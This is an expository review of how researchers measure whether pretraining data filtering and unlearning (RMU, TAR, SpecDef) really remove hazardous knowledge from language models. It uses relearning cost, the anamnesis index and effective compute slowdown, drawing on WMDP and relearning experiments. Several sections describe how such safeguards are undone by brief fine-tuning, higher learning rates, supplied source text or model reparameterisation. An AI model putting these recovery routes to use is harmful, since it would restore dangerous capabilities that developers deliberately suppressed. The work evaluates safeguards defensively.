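# Measuring knowledge removal by the cost of relearning it

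## What filtering and unlearning do, and why a test score is not enough

Some of the text that large language models train on covers subjects that developers would rather their models not master. The usual example is biology that could help someone build a weapon. Developers have two main ways to keep such knowledge out of a model. Pretraining data filtering removes text on the chosen subject before the model first trains. Unlearning changes a model that has already trained on all the text so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Researchers call the knowledge they want to remove the forget domain and the knowledge they want to keep the retain domain.

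Researchers usually check whether filtering or unlearning worked by testing the model on the forget domain and looking for a low score. But a model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge and doesn't show it. A model that lacks the knowledge may also soon gain it if someone retrains it, pastes the relevant paper into its prompt or connects it to a search engine. The risk differs between these cases even though the score is the same.

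### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, which measures how badly it predicted, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as entangled with other learned material and spread across the weights, so nobody can look up an unwanted fact and delete it.

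Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and anyone who has the weights can use it for other purposes. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, so anyone can fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, users only send text to the developer's servers and get text back, although some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service.

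An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and some form of memory. It takes an action, such as running a search or a line of code, and uses the result to choose its next action. An agent can end a task with information that its weights never contained.

### Filtering the training data

The most fully documented open filtering pipeline is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents of the kind they wanted to exclude, then searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the main collection, went through with no further check. The string search comes first because it takes little compute.

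They then tried two filters. The strong filter dropped every document that the list had caught. The weak filter did the same for the main collection. In the last phase of training, which uses a richer mix of scientific and instructional text, it instead passed the caught documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell proxy documents from ordinary biology. The classifier let roughly half of them back in, which cut the share of documents lost in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. O'Brien and colleagues also repeated some text when training the filtered models, so that these models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered comparison model. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done worse only because it had trained on fewer tokens.

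Filtering whole documents is crude, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English pages that happened to quote a few French phrases. If a model can learn from fragments, a document filter has to throw out many good pages to catch them all. So Rathi and Radford had a classifier label individual tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the forget tokens as context, but its errors in predicting them do not change the weights. The other version also replaces each forget token with a blank placeholder. Loss masking keeps the sentences whole, but the model may still build some representation of the forbidden material. The placeholder removes that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

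Either way, someone has to choose how strict the classifier should be. Rathi and Radford tried settings that removed from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. A stricter setting removes more of the forget domain but also more text on related subjects. No setting catches everything, so the model still sees some of the subject, though much less of it. This probably leaves it close to ignorant of precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against general tendencies such as toxic language, which need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

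### Unlearning, with RMU as the example

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result of unlearning as a model that behaves like a new one trained on the original data without the part to forget. That new model is called the reference model, and it is the standard for complete removal. Hardly anyone can afford to train a reference model for a large system, and outside auditors do not have the data. Most work on large models therefore has a looser goal, that the model should stop reproducing the forget material and keep everything else. This goal is easier to test, but a model can meet it while still containing all of the forget material.

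Unlearning methods differ in what they target. Gradient ascent, the crudest, reverses training on the forget text to raise the model's loss there. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead alters the model's internal representations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

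As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. These are the model's internal representations of the text. RMU picks one layer, fairly early in the model, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It also draws one random direction, a vector $u$ of length one, and keeps it fixed throughout. Then it fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text at once, with the loss

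$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that the experimenter sets. The first term drags the activations for forget-domain text towards $c\,u$, a large vector that means nothing. The second penalizes any change in the activations for other text. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing such oversized activations, so the model loses the thread whenever the forget domain comes up.

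RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. For the biology forget text, Li and colleagues used papers that the exam's question writers had drawn on, but not the questions themselves, because they wanted the forgetting to spread to a whole field. For the retain text they used general encyclopedia prose, because training on text too close to the forget domain tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. As a result, the treated model also got much worse at introductory virology and computer security, which the second term did not protect.

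### Suppression and removal

Li and colleagues were unsure whether RMU removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it. With changes to just three layers, they wrote, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also had some evidence of removal. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations, did barely better than chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if an early layer outputs noise, the later layers have no useful input, and a probe will find nothing in their activations even if their weights are unchanged.

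Knowledge is suppressed if the model still stores it but does not show it, and removed if the model no longer stores it. Shankar and colleagues add a level in between, where the internal trace is weaker but not gone. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting in the strict sense of matching the reference model.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that test scores won't always match what a model still knows. It treats the forbidden concept as a variable and bounds how much information about it survives in the output and in the hidden states. The amount in the output can be tiny because it depends on the decoder, the final stage that turns hidden states into words, and training can make the decoder insensitive to the concept. The amount in the hidden states depends on the rest of the network and stays above zero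 whatever the decoder does. A method that works only on outputs can therefore pass every question-and-answer test while leaving the hidden states nearly unchanged.

Some methods aim to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a review ("systematization of knowledge"), defends this as pragmatic, since true removal would often mean changing all of a model's parameters, which could damage its other abilities, and would still be hard to guarantee. That seems reasonable for a company that has to stop a chatbot from reciting a copyrighted book, but suppression is a poor defense against someone who has the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which brief fine-tuning, or just supplying the opening words of the answer, brought back the supposedly forgotten material. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, has the same weakness.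 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, relays the description of safety training as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there, and presents filtering as the response because it keeps the model from acquiring the capability in the first place.

Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but it doesn't prove it, because a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology might learn a neighboring specialty quickly from scratch. Only a comparison with a reference model can distinguish recovered knowledge from fast new learning, so it matters that the reference model is missing.

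### WMDP, the usual stand-in

Publishing an exam on how to build a weapon would be irresponsible, so the standard substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, about knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbor of or a component of the dangerous material. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. After RMU, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by one point.

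Some direct evidence supports using WMDP as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. The one small model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together. The second claim is sound. The first is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much shakier for one trained specifically to score low, because suppressing knowledge without removing it produces the same low score.

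The multiple-choice format also lets a model get answers right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent on the biology questions. They therefore made a version with 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and another with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Even without these shortcuts, a score measures only recall of facts. Real misuse may also require reading images and using tools, as they point out, and no multiple-choice exam tests those skills.

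Other proxies are further from dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology, because their models (at most 1.8 billion parameters) are too weak to give any signal on actual dangerous capabilities. Researchers can experiment openly on a harmless subject, but this can make recovery look easier than it would be for dangerous knowledge. Anyone who repeats a WMDP recovery experiment starts with suitable text that others have already collected. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous text to be substantially harder to collect, and say it is not well understood how that effort relates to the success of fine-tuning.

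### From "does it know?" to "what would it cost to know?"

A low test score doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge, has it but doesn't show it, or could soon acquire it. Researchers have therefore increasingly asked what it takes to bring the model up to a given level. The relearning cost is the least compute, data, money or interaction found to do this. For instance, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences and reports how much compute a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

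The cost of recovering removed knowledge depends on who is trying to recover it. It differs for an outsider who can only send prompts to a closed service, someone with the weights on their own machines, and the developer's own staff. It also depends on which of three routes they use.

Someone can change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on text from the forget domain. This requires access to the weights or to a provider that sells fine-tuning, along with computation and suitable text. Whether the knowledge was suppressed or never there should matter most here, because a model whose knowledge was suppressed has less to learn.

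The model can also read the information in its prompt. A user pastes in a paper, or a search tool fetches it, and the model answers from the text with its weights unchanged. Researchers test for this by asking the same questions closed-book, with no source text, and open-book, with the relevant passage supplied. Filtering does not block this route, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given the passage. Someone still has to find the text, and how hard that is depends mostly on how public the knowledge is.

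Learning by acting needs no text that contains the answer. An agent tries something, observes the result and keeps a note, and after enough rounds it may work out the knowledge that filtering removed. The natural unit for measuring this is the interaction step, which is one action and the observation that follows it. O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuning, reading and the two together, but not learning by acting. For an agent whose surroundings give it clear feedback, this may well be the hardest way of relearning to prevent, since there is no document to withhold.

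## How the cost of relearning is defined and calculated

Psychologists measured memory by the cost of relearning long before language models existed. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to know what remains of a memory that a person can no longer recite. Roediger (1985) retells his example of someone who learned a poem by heart and, half a year later, cannot recall it however hard they try. This person would score zero on a recall test. But if they can relearn the poem in less time than it first took, some trace of it must have survived, and the time saved measures how much.

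### Savings

Ebbinghaus was his own subject. In a typical test he memorized eight lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each list twice without a mistake. After an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he learned the same lists again to the same standard. With $L$ for the first learning time and $L_t$ for the time needed after an interval $t$, the proportion of work saved is

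$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

Suppose the lists take 1,000 seconds to learn and 600 seconds to relearn later. The savings are 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent. Ebbinghaus subtracted 85 seconds from the denominator, because the final recitations took about that long and he didn't count reciting as learning. His formula gives 400 out of 915, or about 44 percent.

An hour after learning the material, Ebbinghaus needed half of the original work to relearn it. After a month, relearning still took a fifth less work than the original learning. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one volunteer who spent 70 hours repeating the experiment.

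The denominator $L$ is the cost of learning the material for a learner with no trace of it. Ebbinghaus could measure this by timing himself on lists he had never seen. Nobody has this number for a language model, which learns virology incidentally during pretraining, so researchers need to measure it on a second model, and the natural choice is the reference model.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that the savings percentage doesn't depend on how well the person first learned the list, or on whether the standard is 30 percent correct or 100 percent. Their proof assumes that memory strength grows in proportion to study time, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well. The result probably does not carry over to language models, because their loss usually falls quickly at the start of fine-tuning and slowly afterwards. A model could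 show large savings against an easy target and small ones against a hard target, so a savings figure for a model means little unless the target is also given.

### Relearn time in image classifiers

Unlearning researchers applied the idea to image classifiers, which are small enough that training a reference model is practical. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) start from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Deleting its output for the digit 9 stops the network from ever answering "9", but its weights may hold as much information about nines as before. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which no readout, meaning anything computed from the weights, should reveal whether the network trained on the forgotten data. They also prove that no readout can distinguish the treated network from the reference network better than a direct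 comparison of the two distributions of weights.

The time a network takes to relearn the forgotten data is one possible readout. The follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), uses this time as a proxy for the information that remains in the weights. One method it tests continues training on the retain data in the hope that the network will forget the rest. This method did poorly on every readout and, according to the paper, does not remove information from the weights.

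Other researchers adopted the measure. Tarun and colleagues used relearning time to evaluate unlearning, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, note. Chundawat and colleagues turned it into a ratio, the anamnesis index (anamnesis is Greek for recollection):

$$\text{anamnesis index} = \frac{\text{relearn time of the unlearned model}}{\text{relearn time of a model retrained from scratch without the data}}$$

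If the unlearned model needs 600 steps and the retrained model needs 1,000, the index is 0.6. This is equivalent to Ebbinghaus's example, since the savings are one minus the index. An index near 1 means the unlearned model relearns like one that never saw the data, and an index near 0 means it barely forgot anything.

An index well above 1 can be evidence of a trace left by the data rather than of more thorough forgetting, because a model that is unusually slow to relearn one subject differs from the reference model just as surely as one that is unusually fast. Golatkar and colleagues warn of a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide some data makes it more noticeable.

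### Whether it is gone, and what it costs to get

The anamnesis index answers the question of whether unlearning removed the knowledge. It does not answer how expensive the knowledge is to obtain, because dividing by the reference model's time cancels out the scale. These invented cases show how the two questions come apart:

| Steps to relearn, unlearned model | Steps to learn, reference model | Anamnesis index | Did unlearning remove it? | Is it expensive to obtain? |
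|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1.0 | Yes, on this test | No |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 1.0 | Yes, on this test | Yes |
| 15 | 30 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 15,000 | 30,000 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

Most formal work on unlearning is about removal. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) calls removal exact when the treated model's predictions have the same distribution as the reference model's. A weaker standard, $\epsilon$-certified removal, lets the probability of any output differ from the retrained model's by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an output can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely than under retraining.

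As Mercuri and colleagues state them, these definitions constrain only a model's predictions. A model could satisfy them and still relearn faster than the reference model, because its weights may differ. Golatkar and colleagues' standard rules this out. Relearn time is a readout of the weights, so if the two distributions of weights match, the distributions of relearn times match too. This guarantees only that the treated model is as hard to teach as the reference model, which may itself be very easy to teach.

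How easily a model relearns removed knowledge depends on what else it knows. Golatkar and colleagues point out that anyone can guess that a deleted set of face photographs shows people with two eyes. Removal only requires the model to lose the additional information that the deleted data supplied. Mercuri and colleagues similarly note that a model retrained without the deleted data may still score high on it if the remaining data is similar. So a model that knows plenty of ordinary biology can pass a removal test on virology and still learn virology quickly.

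If a pretraining filter catches all the target data, the filtered model is its own reference model, so its index is 1 by construction. This is a good result for someone who wanted their personal data erased, but a developer worried about weapons learns very little from it and needs to know the absolute cost of relearning.

### What a measurement has to fix

An absolute relearning cost depends on the procedure used to measure it, so comparing two of them requires knowing the starting model, target, data, optimizer, learning rate, and unit for each.

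The starting model includes everything its developer did to it after pretraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared a range of safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Using one model avoids mistaking differences between models for differences between safeguards. The treated versions still began recovery at different levels. On the WMDP biology questions, one unlearning method, ELM, left the model at 20 percent, and another, SimNPO, left it at 34 percent.

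The relearning target can be parity, where the treated model matches the unfiltered baseline, or an absolute score, such as 60 percent on a fixed exam. Parity is useful for judging a safeguard because it marks the point at which the safeguard no longer makes any difference on that measure. However, its significance depends on the baseline: parity with a weak model may be no concern, while a strong model can become worrying well before it reaches parity. An absolute score allows comparison across models, but a small model may never reach it.

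Hu and colleagues argue that the training text in earlier relearning experiments may have contained direct answers to the test questions. If it did, nobody can tell whether the model recalled suppressed knowledge or learned the answers from that text. This ambiguity matters a great deal for a claim that knowledge was removed. It matters less for a claim about the cost of relearning, since someone who has the answers can train on them either way, but the result then applies only to people who have such data.

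The number of steps needed to relearn depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. In Rosati and colleagues' tests on the model they had treated with RMU, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate reached 56 percent on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps. When they changed only the learning rate, making it 30 times higher, fine-tuning reached 65 percent in an average of 23 steps. Rathi and Radford therefore choose, for each model, the learning rate that reaches parity in the fewest steps.

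The units are easy to convert in principle. Multiplying steps by tokens per step gives total tokens, and multiplying that by the computation per token gives FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of training). Hardware prices that year convert FLOPs to dollars. For an agent that learns by acting, the unit is the interaction step. But papers often omit a conversion factor, so readers can't compare 500 steps in one paper with 5 million tokens in another.

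*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) counts only the forget-domain tokens that a model needs to match the baseline's loss. A 254-million-parameter model treated with RMU needed 13 million of these tokens, and one trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million. This unit is useful when forget-domain text is scarce, but it leaves out any other text in the training mix and the effort of collecting the forget-domain text.

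Rathi and Radford express the fine-tuning needed as a proportion of pretraining compute, and by that measure larger models need less. The absolute amount can still rise as the proportion falls. In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of a 1-billion-token pretraining run is 10 million tokens, and 0.1 percent of a 30-billion-token run is 30 million. Whether the larger model is easier to restore therefore depends on whether we compare proportions or absolute amounts.

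### Effective compute slowdown

A different measure needs no fine-tuning. It estimates the compute needed to train an unfiltered model to the same loss on medical text as the filtered model. Rathi and Radford train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot their loss against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic. They then find the compute at which the unfiltered line reaches the filtered model's loss.

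A straight line on such a plot is a power law. With $C$ for training compute, $\ell$ for loss, and $a$ and $b$ for two constants that describe the unfiltered series,

$$\ell = a\,C^{-b}$$

The exponent $b$ says how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Solving for compute gives

$$C = \left(\frac{a}{\ell}\right)^{1/b}$$

Now take a filtered and an unfiltered model that both trained with compute $C$, and call their forget-domain losses $\ell_f$ and $\ell_u$. The unfiltered model got to $\ell_u$ with $C = (a/\ell_u)^{1/b}$. To get only as far as $\ell_f$, an unfiltered model would have needed $C_{\text{eff}} = (a/\ell_f)^{1/b}$. The effective compute slowdown is the ratio of the two, in which $a$ cancels:

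$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{eff}}} = \left(\frac{\ell_f}{\ell_u}\right)^{1/b}$$

As an illustration, take $b = 0.1$. If filtering raises the forget-domain loss by 10 percent, the slowdown is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. If the loss is 2.42 times as high, the slowdown is $2.42^{10}$, or about 7,000, which happens to be the size of the largest slowdown that Rathi and Radford report. The tenth power turns modest differences in loss into huge differences in compute. It does the same to errors: a 5 percent error in the loss ratio changes the slowdown by more than 60 percent. The result depends even more on $b$, as these illustrative values show:

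| Loss ratio, filtered to unfiltered | Slowdown if $b = 0.05$ | Slowdown if $b = 0.1$ | Slowdown if $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.42 | 47 million | 6,900 | 83 |

Rathi and Radford interpolate between neighboring points, so they don't have to commit to one value of $b$. This works well as long as the matching loss falls between those of two models they trained. They report that their models span two orders of magnitude of compute, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 is nearly four orders of magnitude, so the matching unfiltered model would seem to be smaller than any in the series. If so, the largest figures come from extrapolating below the smallest model and are better read as "thousands" than as precise multiples. The pure power law is also a simplification, since many fits add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of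 training removes. Including it changes the result when the loss is close to that constant.

Effective compute slowdown is different from relearning cost. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. The filtered model should catch up much faster than the tiny unfiltered model would, because it already knows grammar, chemistry and a good deal of biology that the tiny model doesn't. Rathi and Radford therefore measure fine-tuning to parity in a separate experiment.

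The same kind of calculation can measure how much a safeguard slows learning on the retain domain. Shilov and colleagues test a method that confines forget-domain learning to a set of weights that the developer later deletes. They estimate that it makes training on general knowledge 6 percent less efficient in compute. A developer would want to know the slowdown on both the forget domain and everything else.

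### Why every measured cost is an upper bound

The relearning cost is the minimum over all the methods someone might try, including every choice of text, optimizer and learning rate, and techniques nobody has published yet. An experiment tries only a few of these. If one of them restores the knowledge for 100 dollars, the true minimum is at most 100 dollars, and a better method may do it for 10. No finite number of successful experiments can rule out a lower minimum.

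Failed attempts at relearning are even weaker evidence of a high cost. Rosati and colleagues tested TAR, a method built to withstand fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, the model scored 31 percent on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps, barely above where it started. At a learning rate five times higher, it passed 60 percent in an average of 126 steps. A team that had tried only the lowest rate could have honestly reported that the safeguard survived 510 steps. Developers have little incentive to search hard for the setting that breaks their safeguard, so how hard they searched matters about as much as the cost they report.

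Measured costs are also less precise than they look, because researchers test a model only at intervals during fine-tuning. If they test every 100 steps, and the model misses the target at step 300 and reaches it at step 400, the cost is more than 300 and at most 400 steps, but most papers report only 400. The step counts in Rosati and colleagues' table look like averages of multiples of ten, which suggests that they tested every ten steps. A ten-step interval hardly matters for a cost of 500 steps, but for a cost of 20 steps the uncertainty is half the measured value.

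This interval describes one run with one method. Another method could succeed in fewer than 300 steps, so the interval's lower end is not a lower bound on the relearning cost. A model's score is also noisy and can rise above the target at one test and drop below it at the next. Repeating the run with different random seeds and requiring the score to stay above the target for several tests in a row would help.

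### Relearning convergence delay

Any cost defined by a target ignores what happens on the way to it. Two models may reach parity at the same step, one having climbed steadily and the other having stayed ignorant until the last moment. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a metric without a target. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forgotten data and, at every step, record how far its error is above the lowest error that training on this data could reach. The relearning convergence delay is the sum of these gaps over the whole run:

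$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^{\infty} \left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right] dt$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of relearning, $\theta^*$ is the fully retrained end point, and $\Phi$ is the error on the forgotten data. On a graph of error against steps, the delay is the area between the curve and its floor. In practice, Tran and Woo add up this gap over a fixed number of steps.

Suppose one model starts with an excess error of 2, and each step halves it. The gaps are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4. Another model starts with an excess error of 1, but each step removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so its gaps add up to 10. The first model would do worse on a test before relearning, but the second is harder to teach as measured by the delay.

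Tran and Woo also prove bounds on the delay. For a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, the delay lies between zero and

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\right)$$

The bracket is the initial excess loss. The fraction is the condition number, the steepest curvature of the bowl divided by the shallowest. A large condition number means a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent is slow. In the invented example, the condition numbers would be 2 and 10, and multiplying each by its initial excess loss gives the totals of 4 and 10. The theory therefore suggests that raising the starting loss or making the loss surface harder to descend would slow relearning.

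Neural networks do not have convex losses, and this matters in the experiments. Tran and Woo designed their own unlearning method to increase the delay. On image classifiers, it generally did so while keeping accuracy close to that of retrained models. Changing the step size changed the scores but mostly not the ranking of methods. They then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to remove its ability to produce nude images. There they used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and the method shortened the delay instead. Adding their components to an existing unlearning method called ESD lowered the delay from 538 to 517, and adding them to another, SalUn, lowered it from 530 to 507. The models that produced fewer nude images relearned faster. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam's behavior.

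The metric also doesn't separate the two questions that the anamnesis index does. Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as a sign that the forgotten data has less influence on the model. This is reasonable up to the reference model's delay. A delay longer than that means that someone has made the model resistant to learning one subject, which may be useful against misuse but isn't evidence of removal.

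### What theory can guarantee

These measures all describe experimental results. A safety case would be much stronger with a proof that no method can restore the knowledge below a certain cost. Nobody seems to have published such a lower bound for language models, though one may have been overlooked. The lower end of Tran and Woo's result is zero, so it does not guarantee any delay, and the upper end holds only for convex losses.

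Rosati and colleagues come closest, and their main result is negative. They write that no existing method for making open weights resist training has theoretical guarantees, and they try to supply some from the mathematics of optimization. For a convex loss, the best guarantee for a method that uses only gradients is that the excess loss falls to $\varepsilon$ within roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,d^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

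steps, where $L$ measures the greatest curvature of the loss surface and $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. A defender could try to increase either quantity. Distance offers little room, they argue, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves curvature. Under this formula, raising it a hundredfold multiplies the number of steps by ten.

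Their algorithm, SpecDef, raises the curvature by increasing some of the singular values of a few weight matrices, which determine how strongly the matrices stretch their inputs, and then inserting extra layers that cancel the change. The model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning has to take much smaller steps or it diverges. This provably slows ordinary fine-tuning. However, Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who knows what the defender did can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size, and that this holds for a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, including their own.

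The failure occurred even though the theorem about slow training was correct, because the theorem described a particular loss surface and the person with the weights could change that surface. A lower bound on relearning cost would have to cover every such change, every choice of training text, and every way of recovering the knowledge without changing the weights. Rosati and colleagues' analysis also leaves out people who can afford to train a model from scratch. For them, the cost of training a new model is an upper limit on the cost of restoring an old one. The only available estimates between zero and that limit come from experiments.

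## Relearning experiments on models that were unlearned after training

Early relearning experiments on language models counted the fine-tuning steps an unlearned model needed to regain its old score. Most had no reference model, so a fast return to that score could mean either that the model recovered knowledge it still had or that it learned the material again quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call this missing baseline the main problem with relearning time.

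The fine-tuning text can also contain answers to the test questions. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a retitled version of *Jogging the Memory*, cites as an example an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that used the first three Harry Potter books to restore a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. Those books answer some of the questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

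### Testing on facts that the fine-tuning never taught

Deeb and Roger avoided both problems by choosing nearly unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made a model unlearn all of the facts, which they split into five groups of 157. Then they fine-tuned the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model infer the year of another, so if the score on the fifth group rises, the answers must already have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

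The design rests on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and train and treat a model there in the same way. If unlearning really removed the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the mutual information has to be zero:

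$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in. The definition only makes sense for facts a model can't guess from general knowledge.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget text while lowering it on the retain text. They compared treated models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on the knowledge to be kept. The methods unlearned from plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. Apart from the years of events, the facts came from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions and from distant subject categories of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The measure of recovery was

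$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. That slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the ratio includes points earned by guessing. If the original model scores 64 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 56. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn on four-option questions from both scores leaves about 31 points out of 39, or 80 percent. On either calculation, most of the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning.

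Recovering the knowledge took very little training. Each run went through the 628 questions six times, and Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result. Choosing the best result by its score on the held-out questions inflates that score slightly through luck. They put the statistical uncertainty at up to about 5.5 points, which is far too small to explain the recovery.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge. They increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained knowledge fell to 25 percent. Fine-tuning still recovered most of the accuracy on the years of events, so RMU had not removed these facts even at a strength that badly damaged the model.

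Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that the model had only recently learned. They invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after the other two methods. This is close to the result for a model that had never seen the birth years, which reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but many unlearning benchmarks also teach a model invented facts and then remove them. These benchmarks may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

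### What the design proves and what it does not

If fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts quickly restores other, independent ones, this shows that the unlearning method suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Slow or no recovery shows only that this way of recovering the knowledge was slow or ineffective. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Fine-tuning on some facts might then not restore the others, even though all of them would still be in the weights.

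To see how serious this problem is, they taught a model the invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the rest, so the facts stayed where they were. They also had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than refuse the whole topic. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98 to 35 percent, and fine-tuning on some of the hidden facts quickly raised it to 83 percent. So the test can find facts hidden one by one, at least in this artificial case.

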